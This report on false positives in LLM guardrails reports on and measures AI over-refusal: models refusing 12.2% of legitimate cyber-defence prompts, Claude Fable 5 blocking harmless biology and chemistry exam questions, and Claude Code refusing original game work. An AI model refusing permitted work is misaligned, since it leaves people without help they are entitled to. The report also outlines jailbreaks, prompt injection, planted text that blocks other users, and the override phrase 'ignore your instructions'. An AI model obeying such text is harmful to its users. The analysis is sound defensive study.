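# Managing False Positives in LLM Prompt Guardrails

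## What is a prompt guardrail, and what counts as a false positive?

A prompt guardrail is a filter between a large language model and its users. It checks what users send, or what the model writes back, and acts on anything it flags, most often by blocking it. Companies add guardrails because a model's own training does not stop every misuse. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent. Others use prompt injection, placing text in a web page or e-mail that the model will later process so that it follows their instructions instead of its user's. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, defines a guardrail as a separate system that monitors and controls the exchange without changing the main model's weights, the numbers set by training. An operator can therefore add, tighten or remove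 a guardrail without retraining the main model.

A false positive is a request that the operator's policy permits but the guardrail flags. Identifying one requires knowing what the policy permits and which part of the system rejected the request, and a blocked user usually cannot find out either.

### One request through the system

Suppose a customer asks a software company's support assistant how to configure the product, and mentions that she runs it alongside a rival product as a backup. The company permits this question but forbids asking the assistant to compare the two products. The rule and the question are based on a sample in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the manual for a gateway through which companies route their calls to language models.

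The input check comes first on that gateway. Software extracts the text of the customer's latest message and sends it, with the written rule, to a second language model that acts as judge. It does not send earlier turns of the conversation, attachments or the assistant's instructions. The judge returns a verdict, flagged or not, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Any "flagged" verdict blocks the request, whatever the confidence. An operator can set up to three blocking checks at this stage. They run in parallel, and the first to trigger ends the request, so the main model never receives the message and the customer's application gets an error that names the guardrail. If the message passes them all, one more check may rewrite the text, for instance by replacing an e-mail address with a placeholder. The main model then answers, and output checks of the same design examine the answer before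 the customer gets it.

A harmless question can therefore be stopped at several points. If three input checks each flag 1% of harmless messages, together they stop between 1% and 3%, depending on how much their errors overlap. The main model may then refuse to answer, or an output check may block the answer. Databricks also blocks a request when a check times out or returns something the gateway cannot parse. The customer still gets no answer, but no check misjudged her question, so the fix is to make the check run more reliably rather than to improve its rule.

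### Patterns, classifiers and judges

Giving a language model a written rule is only one way to build a guardrail. Wang and colleagues classify guardrails by technique as rule-based, model-based or LLM-based.

A rule-based guardrail compares text with a fixed list or pattern. Bedrock Guardrails, a product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can filter specific words and phrases. It also supports regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe a text pattern, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card. These rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can work out why one fired. But they don't account for meaning, so a list with the rival's name on it flags the customer above every time.

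A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that gives a text a score. The text passes if its score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise the filter removes it (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, 2025). An operator can move the threshold quickly, but changing what the score measures takes much longer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier is trained on those labels without receiving the policy text. Because the classifier learns its rule from examples, the team can't fix a wrong rule by editing text and has to gather new examples and retrain.

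An LLM judge receives the policy and the content together and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning, so an edit to the policy takes effect at the next request. For the customer with two products, the operator can write a counterexample into the judge's instructions, as the Databricks sample does. Judges are slower and more expensive than classifiers, typically five to ten times slower according to Kuamr and colleagues. They are not always more accurate, either. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-safeguard as a judge of this kind, concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat it.

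In practice, operators mix the techniques. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to identify anything in the subject area, then has a reasoning model review what they find. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a different combination, in which staff write the rules in a document they call a constitution, develop training data from it, and train a classifier on the data. Editing the written rules still means retraining the classifier.

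### What happens to a flagged request

Blocking is the simplest action a guardrail can take. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists two more, masking and detecting. Masking replaces the offending text with a tag and lets the rest through, and AWS allows it only for sensitive information such as names and e-mail addresses. Detecting only records what the guardrail found. Databricks calls this option Log, and the general term is monitor mode.

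Anthropic uses another action, the fallback. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the request can go automatically to a different Claude model, which in some categories is less capable. The response includes the name of the model that answered. After that, later requests in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if the developer keeps the feature on. One false positive can therefore leave a user with a less capable model for a good part of a working session, even for questions that no classifier would have flagged.

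Depending on what the filter does when it flags something, a false positive can leave the user with no answer, an answer with part missing, a weaker answer, or (in monitor mode) no change at all. We can tell little about how much a filter harms its users from its false-positive rate unless we also know which action it takes.

### Errors, refusals and rules that people dislike

Many complaints about guardrails are about over-refusal, in which the main model itself declines a harmless request, whether or not a guardrail is in front of it. The two kinds of refusal look much alike on a screen. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal on Claude's interface carries a machine-readable stop reason, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, so developers can tell them apart. They need different fixes, because loosening a guardrail won't stop the main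 model from refusing.

In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) add two contrasts between guardrails and model refusals. A guardrail's block is final because the input never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing. A detector also produces a score that researchers can study at every threshold, whereas a refusal comes out of training and text generation. Both contrasts hold for the detectors Shire and Kim had in mind but fit other designs less well, since a fallback passes the request to a model and a word list has no score.

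The other common complaint is about the policy. If the customer had asked which of the two products was better, the guardrail would have been correct to block her, because it would have been applying the operator's rule. Her question would have been harmless, and she might well think the rule petty. Better training data or a better judge would only make the guardrail block such questions more reliably.

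The same division appears in biology, where more is at stake. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model, then narrowed the block in August 2026. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, Opus 5. These requests are dual use, meaning that they can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the sender's purpose is not clear from the text. If a toxicologist's work triggers the fallback, the policy caused it, so a more accurate classifier will not help her unless the policy changes or exempts people like her.

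Anthropic does not want to block a patient who asks about lab results, but it accepts some such blocks because it sets the classifier's boundary well within the range of harmless requests. It calls the band between that boundary and the dual-use requests a safety margin, and it counts blocks in that band as false positives. That seems right, because the policy permits these requests. Flagging them is an error by definition, even if someone chose to tolerate it and nothing malfunctioned.

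A single guardrail category can produce both classification errors and correct decisions under a disputed rule. In June 2026, users objected that Fable 5 was silently downgrading requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make each downgrade visible but kept the restriction, citing in part its terms, which prohibit using the model to build competing ones. People who object to that restriction disagree with the policy. However, Anthropic's developer guide warns that benign machine-learning work can trigger the same category. If a student's coursework is downgraded, that is a classification error, even though it carries the same label and message as a request from a competitor Anthropic means to stop.

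### Four outcomes and two rates

Once the policy is fixed, every request has one of four outcomes. If the request is an attack, meaning anything the policy forbids, the guardrail either blocks it (a correct block) or lets it through (a missed attack, or false negative). If the request is harmless, the guardrail either lets it through or blocks it (a false positive).

Two rates describe false positives, and people often confuse them. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail flags. The share of wrong blocks is the share of blocked requests that were harmless. Both rates have the same numerator, but their denominators are very different.

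Take a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. It blocks 950 attacks. It also blocks 1% of 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 9,990. Of 10,940 blocks, then, about 91% are wrong, although the false-positive rate is 1%. Now leave the guardrail as it is and let attacks make up one prompt in ten:

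| Per day | Attacks are 1 in 1,000 | Attacks are 1 in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks blocked | 950 | 95,000 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 5,000 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Harmless prompts let through | 989,010 | 891,000 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of wrong blocks | 91% | 9% |

In general, if *a* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are wrong is *f*(1 − *a*) / (*f*(1 − *a*) + *d* × *a*). When *a* is tiny, harmless prompts so outnumber attacks that even a low false-positive rate can make most blocks wrong. Catching every attack instead of 95% of them would barely change the 91%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower it to about half.

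Axelsson (2000) applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer logs for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms if too many were false.

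The same effect appears with current detectors. Shire and Kim used one prompt-injection detector's error rates to calculate what share of its flags would be wrong in different mixes of traffic. About 11% would be wrong with nine harmless prompts for each attack, and 93% with 999. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, did the same for software that checks the records of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by calling tools) for signs of hijacking. If 2% of sessions are attacks, one of their detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These figures are projections from test data, and neither group counted false alerts in live traffic, but the share of alerts that are false clearly rises as attacks become rarer.

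Although 91% of the prompts blocked in the example are benign, the guardrail still works as a filter. About 1 in 20,000 of the prompts it lets through is an attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 before filtering. But a block is weak evidence about any single person. It raises the chance that a prompt is an attack from 0.1% to about 9%, which may justify sending the prompt to a weaker model but would be a poor reason to suspend the account.

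A high share of wrong blocks also doesn't prove that a filter is bad. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, includes a pattern-based guard for which 91% of the alerts were false, the same share as in the worked example. That guard flagged 78% of harmless runs, and 8.1% of the runs in the test were rogue. A bad filter facing fairly common attacks can have the same share of wrong blocks as a decent filter facing rare ones, so the false-positive rate is needed to tell them apart.

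An advantage of the false-positive rate is that, at a fixed threshold, it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) stresses that this is also true of the rate of missed attacks. The false-positive rate does depend on which harmless requests are counted. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions, the share of one detector's alerts that were true ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Calculating the share of blocks that are wrong also requires the frequency of attacks, which most operators do not know. Published tests are little help because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, and none of the evaluations varied the share. If a vendor measures the share of its flags that are correct on a test set like these, the figure will be far higher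 than on traffic where attacks are rare.

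## Why do guardrails block harmless requests, and how often?

Guardrails usually flag a harmless request because it resembles forbidden ones in some way, such as sharing a word or a subject with them, or appearing in a conversation that has already gone wrong. Operators cause more false positives when they run several filters at once, and outsiders can trigger some deliberately. Researchers have measured most of these causes, and the false positive rates they report range from 0% to 100%, largely because they tested very different kinds of harmless request.

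### Trigger words

Word lists react to single words, and certain words also sway trained classifiers and judges, even though these process the whole sentence.

Hao Li and colleagues published a test set called NotInject in 2025 to measure this. All its prompts are harmless, but each contains one, two or three trigger words, which are words common in prompt injections. For instance, a question about whether it is safe to ignore a compiler warning contains "ignore", which also appears in "ignore your instructions". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on NotInject. IBM's Granite Guardian did worst, flagging 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word, 5.31% of those with two and 10.62% of those with three. These percentages imply 113 prompts per group, so the count rose from 2 to 12. Five other guards also made more errors with three trigger words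 than with one, but the increase was never more than four prompts, which could be chance. The remaining two flagged nothing.

Lek and colleagues blame false positives on how developers train guards. Most guards learn to produce a single verdict, safe or unsafe. A guard can do this by relying on any fragment that separates the two labels in the training data, and nothing in the training makes it account for the rest of the sentence. To test this idea, the researchers fed prompts to guards one piece at a time and recorded the estimated probability of harm after each piece. In a request built around the phrase "credit card details", the estimate jumped as soon as the phrase appeared, and moving the phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict.

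Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how well the whole text fits each label and picks the label with the better fit. It made no errors on NotInject, which partly supports the explanation. But the scoring method made little difference on XSTest, a set of prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote to catch exaggerated caution. When they had the same model predict the verdict directly, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell only from 0.888 to 0.886.

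Errors are much more common on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, a widely used open guard, flagged 23% of them, and the smaller of two Granite models flagged 72%. The largest ShieldGemma model, from Google, flagged only 2%, but its average F1 on the sets that mix harmful and harmless text was 0.36. This suggests that it flags few harmless prompts because it flags too little text of any kind.

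Unusual typing, like an unusual word, can cause a guard to flag a harmless request. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) took 450 harmless Russian requests and changed only how they were typed. Their guard flagged 5.3% of the originals, 17.3% of the versions in capitals and 26.2% of the versions typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Attackers disguise requests in these ways, so guards come to associate the disguise itself with harm. The errors remained even though the team had trained the guard on both harmless and harmful examples in the wrong layout.

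### Subjects that attackers and defenders share

On dual-use subjects, guardrails make errors that can't be traced to any single word in the request. A defender who wants to remove a piece of malware and someone who wants to copy it both need to find out how it works.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose. Three models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and the study measured their own over-refusal rather than blocks by a separate guardrail, so the rates are weak evidence about any current filter. But a filter that has only the text of a prompt faces the same difficulty in telling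 legitimate requests from malicious ones.

Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing a machine's weak points before an attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and none of those about analysing logs. The overall rate was 12.2%, so the tasks with very high rates must account for a minority of the prompts.

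It isn't entirely clear what the 12.2% includes. The paper counts evasive replies and generic advice along with flat refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's website, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says degraded answers would raise it. If the summary is right, the defenders went without useful help more than 12.2% of the time.

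The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the other prompts. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but the method they describe sorts prompts by keyword and does not match them in pairs. Part of the gap may come from the topics where those words appear, not the words themselves.

The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained such a word, and that these prompts produced roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals happened without any of the listed words. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier using attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, while one using a numerical representation of the whole prompt's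 meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to refuse prompts that are close in meaning to an attack, whether or not they contain a trigger word, so only removing trigger words from a filter would leave most of this problem in place.

Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance if they reworded only prompts that the models had already refused, because a model may answer on a second attempt anyway. The refusal rate was 50% when a prompt contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but by the same arithmetic that figure is based on only about ten prompts. Still, models have an obvious reason not to rely on such claims, since attackers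 make them too.

A guard's false positive rate can vary widely between sensitive topics, and an average across topics would hide nearly all of that variation. Oblakov and colleagues paired harmful and harmless texts on the same topic, such as drugs and pharmacology. Each topic had 110 harmless requests and 110 harmless replies. Their guard flagged none of the harmless requests about drugs but 24.5% of those about weapons. It flagged 37.3% of the harmless replies about cybercrime and none of those about religion or violence.

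Sometimes the operator knows in advance that a guardrail will block harmless requests across a whole subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected many false positives among biology users and accepted them as a safety margin because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

### Earlier turns in the conversation

Many guards check a reply together with the request that prompted it, and some products send the guard the whole conversation. The surrounding text helps a guard interpret an ambiguous message, but it can also cause the guard to flag a harmless one.

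Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one, and asked the guards to judge only the reply. The verdict should have been the same both times, but when the request was harmful, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 14 for Granite. The share barely changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging replies. A guard that lets the request affect its verdict on the reply may block the main model's refusal of a harmful request, or a safe and useful answer to a badly worded one.

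The experiment covered only single exchanges, so it does not establish how long the effect lasts. But a user who asks one doubtful question and then ten ordinary ones is in a similar position if the guard receives the full history each time. The Databricks gateway described earlier avoids this because its judge gets only the latest message, but for the same reason it misses attacks spread over several turns.

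Hiding the earlier turns doesn't always work either. Oblakov and colleagues gave their guard 71 safe replies from conversations in which users had attempted jailbreaks, but not the users' messages. It flagged 40 of the replies (56%), compared with 4.3% of safe replies in an ordinary test set. Many of the 71 were worded in the voice of the character that the jailbreak had assigned to the model.

### Filters in combination

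Several filters together usually block more harmless requests than any one of them alone. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ), where each *f* is the false-positive rate of one filter. Seven independent filters at 2% each would block about 13% of harmless requests. The figure would be lower if the filters tended to block the same harmless requests.

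Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared this kind of calculation with a real stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and sent it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted every unanswered prompt as a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

Vicuna refused 8 of the prompts with no safeguards. With one safeguard at a time, it refused between 8 and 39, and 60 prompts were refused under at least one of the seven. With all seven together, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard. If the safeguards only passed or blocked prompts, the total would have been 60.

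The extra refusals came from interactions between the safeguards. One safeguard was a system prompt that made the model more likely to refuse. Another sent several altered copies of the prompt to the model and returned an answer from the majority. Both changed the model's input, and combined with the other safeguards they caused refusals that no safeguard caused alone. The full stack refused 398 of 400 prompts (99.5%) from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, compared with the 90% predicted from the safeguards' separate results.

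Few companies would deploy this stack, and the 83% figure doesn't indicate how an ordinary pair of filters would perform. When the authors repeated the test with Llama 2, a more cautious model, half of the 100 prompts failed with no safeguards, and all of them failed with the full stack. In any stack where a layer rewrites the prompt or changes how the model answers, a team has to run harmless prompts through the whole chain because, as this test showed, adding up the errors of the separate layers can give too low a figure.

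### Text planted by someone else

An attacker can also trigger false positives deliberately to block other people's requests. When an assistant works with e-mails, web pages or shared documents, outsiders write some of the text that the guardrail checks. If that text sets off the guardrail, a legitimate user gets no answer even though she wrote nothing suspicious. Security engineers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes a system unavailable to the people entitled to use it.

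The planted text may be a real prompt injection or only resemble one. The flag is an error only in the second case, but the user's experience is the same in both because the guardrail stops a permitted task. The harm is greater if a flag has lasting effects, such as a switch to a weaker model for the rest of the session, and greater still if an automated process stops and nobody notices.

Campbell calls the refusals that the student defenders met "denial of service", but nobody caused them deliberately. The tests in this section all used prompts from researchers, benchmarks or genuine users, so they don't measure how often people cause blocks deliberately. That rate would depend on how many people were trying to do so.

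### Thirty-five guards on the same tests

Oblakov and colleagues ran their guard and 34 others on 44 datasets. Across the pooled results, the median guard flagged 22.7% of harmless texts and missed 22.2% of harmful ones. Their own guard missed fewer harmful texts (15.6%) but flagged 26.8% of harmless ones, more than most of the others did.

The authors make one of the competing products, and three of the 19 dataset groups are their own. They ran each guard once and left out texts for which a guard returned no usable verdict. Small differences between guards therefore mean little, but the differences between datasets are far too large for these limitations to explain. With the same guards and settings, the median false-positive rate was 10.0% on XSTest and 58.3% on OR-Bench-hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench.

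The spread is even clearer for their own guard, which flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests in the team's Russian test, 35.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 60.7% of OR-Bench-hard. A buyer who saw only one of these numbers could misjudge how often the guard flags harmless requests.

An extra round of training against over-blocking cut the guard's false positive rate on OR-Bench-hard from 61% to 20%. But the retrained guard missed 11.6% of disguised harmful requests, up from 9.7%, and the team decided not to release it. Whether that was right depends on how many disguised attacks a service receives, but the decision helps explain why vendors keep shipping guards with error rates they know how to reduce.

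### Claude Fable 5 at its launch

Laboratory tests do not establish what users of a deployed system encounter, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, provides some evidence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes the model's safeguards at the time. Classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who called the model from their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

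Anthropic's early data showed an average fallback rate of fewer than 5% of sessions, though Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, cautions that this figure comes from the vendor. Users also reported blocks that were hard to justify. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Understanding AI described a downgrade after the question "What is protein?", though the same question got a normal answer days later.

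Mike Famulare models infectious diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*, he reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, even when he wrote "Hello". Since a greeting contains nothing to flag, the classifier probably reacted to something sent with it, perhaps project files or stored instructions about his work. That would make this another case of tainted context. Anthropic did not immediately answer The Register's request for refusal numbers.

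An outside test produced a much higher rate than Anthropic's. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 academic questions, or 36%. The report is unsigned, so its author's competence and interests are unknown, but it describes its method clearly enough for others to repeat the test. The author took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent them one at a time through Claude Code. A script counted each usage-policy error as a block. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so a fault in the questions or the script is unlikely.

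The blocks were unevenly spread across subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 9 in college chemistry, 8 in college medicine and 11 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The author had expected virology questions to be flagged, and those 11 blocks are the hardest to call errors because Anthropic restricts virology on purpose. Without virology, Fable 5 blocked 32 of 105 questions, or 30%, so the main finding does not depend on that subject.

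With 15 questions per subject, the test can distinguish a block rate near 100% from one near zero, but not much more. A subject with no blocked questions could still have a true block rate of up to about 18%. No computer security questions were blocked, but Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Exam questions about security concepts may be further from what the classifier targets than the questions Vals AI used.

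*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI also measured how the blocks affected Fable 5's test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the set.

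These refusals did little harm on this test for users with the fallback, because Opus 4.8 answered most of the questions correctly, but developers without it lost well over a third of the answers. On the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks were in the blocked subjects.

Other evaluators got different rates. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long tasks using tools, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Anthropic has since retuned the classifiers, and by September 2026 it listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but it didn't give the rates.

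### Why the figures cannot be compared

Anthropic's 5% and the outside tester's 36% can both be right, because they measure different things.

| Figure | What counts | Out of | Where the prompts come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5%, Anthropic's figure via Tech Jack Solutions | Any fallback, justified or not | Sessions | Real use |
| 36%, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | An error in place of an answer | 120 exam questions | Eight chosen subjects, four of them in biology, chemistry or medicine |
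| At least 37.6%, Vals AI via *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | A refusal by Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 made good | GPQA Diamond questions | Graduate science |
| 12.2%, Campbell and colleagues | A refusal or evasion by the main model | 2,390 prompts | A cyber-defence competition |
| 58.3%, Oblakov and colleagues | An "unsafe" verdict from the median guard | OR-Bench-hard prompts | Harmless prompts that provoke refusals |
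| 83%, Alotaibi and Ahmed | No answer for any reason | 100 prompts | Harmless counterparts of harmful prompts |

Anthropic's figure is the share of sessions with at least one fallback. It includes fallbacks that the policy intended, so it is not a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, a session rate of 5% would mean one flag in about 390 requests. Real flags cluster, however, because a biologist's requests are mostly about biology, and a session with ten flags counts only once. Nobody outside Anthropic can convert the figure into a share of requests without knowing how many requests each session had and how many were flagged. The figure is also an average over all users, so it doesn't describe the experience of any one profession.

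Benchmark designers choose prompts that are likely to cause errors, because a test on which every guard scored perfectly would reveal no faults. OR-Bench-hard is therefore useful for finding mistakes, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many users will complain.

A threshold set carefully on one collection of prompts can fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their filters, a small classifier that uses the main model's internal activity, to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. Accurate reports of how often the same filter blocks harmless requests can therefore differ widely, depending on the prompts tested.

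A service's false-positive rate is the average of its rates on each kind of harmless request, weighted by how common each kind is. In the MMLU test, Fable 5 blocked 71% of the questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. If 2% of a service's harmless requests resembled the first group and the rest resembled the second, its overall false-positive rate would be 1.4%. This estimate is uncertain because finding no blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true rate as high as 6% for the second group, which makes up nearly all the traffic. For a biology teacher who used the service only to prepare exam questions, the rate at launch would have been close to 100%.

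## How does a team learn that a harmless request was blocked?

A guardrail logs every block as a violation, so even a team that knows its guardrail's error rate can't tell which blocks were mistakes without reviewing the requests. Often nobody reviews them until a user complains. Complaints are useful because they come with an explanation, but they cover a small and unrepresentative part of the errors. To learn how many harmless requests it blocks, a team also has to sample its own traffic.

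### From the block message to the review queue

Tetrate's *Handling False Positives*, part of the manual for a product that companies use to manage AI agents, describes how users report mistaken blocks and how administrators review them. The block message links to a form that asks for the application, the user's reason for thinking the block was wrong and, if known, the incident number and type of guardrail. An administrator finds the report in a queue, examines the rule and the content that triggered it, and decides whether the block was an error. If it was, the administrator can narrow the rule, exempt the pattern, lower the rule's severity or switch to monitor mode while working on a fix. Tetrate also advises adding the blocked request to the rule's test cases.

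The incident number is the most useful item on the form because it connects the complaint to the stored record of the block. Without it, the administrator has to work out which of perhaps thousands of blocks the user meant, and the form has no field for when the block happened.

According to *Reporting False Positives for AI Guardrails*, by the security company Netskope, a customer reports a false positive by opening the incident in a list and clicking a button, and can suggest the category it should have had. Netskope's support team receives the case, and the customer can follow its progress. But a blocked employee who has no access to the incident list must first persuade a colleague who does to report it.

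Netskope does not accept false-positive reports about keywords or custom topics, presumably because customers write those rules themselves and only they can correct them. Customers who use these rules therefore need their own review queue.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can report a wrong block directly to OpenAI, which built the classifier. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. Users who think their request was rerouted by mistake can report it with the /feedback command. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a plan to give that command four options (bug, good result, bad result and other) and a text field. None of the options distinguishes a wrong block from a poor answer, so reviewers would depend on what users chose to write.

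OpenAI's early checks also worked largely at the account level, though the company planned to judge individual requests in most cases. When a check flags an account, the request the user reports may be unrelated to the flag, which could stem from an earlier prompt. The reviewer then needs the account's history as well as the reported prompt.

Users who report a flag don't always hear a decision. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a public complaint from a user whom the classifier had flagged during routine work on an interface. People working on the project for OpenAI thanked the user and wrote that the report would help them tune the classifier. Their reply doesn't show whether anyone examined the flag or lifted it.

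### Four possible verdicts

Reviewers who can only accept or reject reports will send some of them to the wrong people. Having at least four verdicts works better: classifier error, correct block, disputed policy and software fault. Classifier errors go to the people who train the classifier or write the judge's instructions, policy disputes to whoever sets the policy, and software faults to the engineers. If the block was correct, the user only needs an explanation.

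It makes sense to rule out a software fault first, because the guardrail's verdict means little if the system wasn't working as its builders intended. The timed-out checks on the Databricks gateway are a simple example, and a bad release is another. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew a change to Guardian, a check that reviews what Codex is about to do. According to the release note quoted in Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, OpenAI restored the earlier version "after rolling back a prompting regression". New instructions had made the check worse, and the engineers could fix this by restoring the old ones, without retraining a classifier or changing the policy.

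People outside the provider often can't tell whether a request was flagged or the system malfunctioned. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a Codex subscriber described noticing that the tool had become slower during the afternoon of 12 February 2026. The subscriber turned on the tool's logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. At least one other user blamed a bug in OpenAI's flagging system for cases like this. A correct flag, a classifier error and a bug would all have produced the same log line, and only OpenAI had the records to tell them apart.

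If the system worked as intended, the reviewer has to decide whether the policy permits the request. In October 2026, Codex users complained of warnings and bans after using the tool for reverse engineering (taking a device or program apart to learn how it works). VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first ban reports to 12 October. Two weeks later, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni publicly replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. He was in effect attributing most of the blocks to classifier error, although OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had affected.

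Anthropic responded differently to a similar wave of complaints that month, after its programming tool, Claude Code, began refusing to work on some video games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) reports that Anthropic employee Addy Osmani confirmed the company had added two sentences to the tool's instructions to steer it away from recreating other people's games. Users who think copying an old game should be allowed are disputing that policy, but refusing an original game is an error, and Osmani invited users to send him such cases. The main model refused these requests, not a separate guardrail, but a reviewer of guardrail complaints would also have to separate objections to the policy from reports of errors.

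When a user objects to a policy that the classifier applied correctly, the reviewer should record a policy dispute, separately from correct blocks and classifier errors. If the reviewer records it only as a correct block, the people who set the policy never find out how many users object to it. If the reviewer records it as a classifier error, engineers may train the classifier to ignore the policy.

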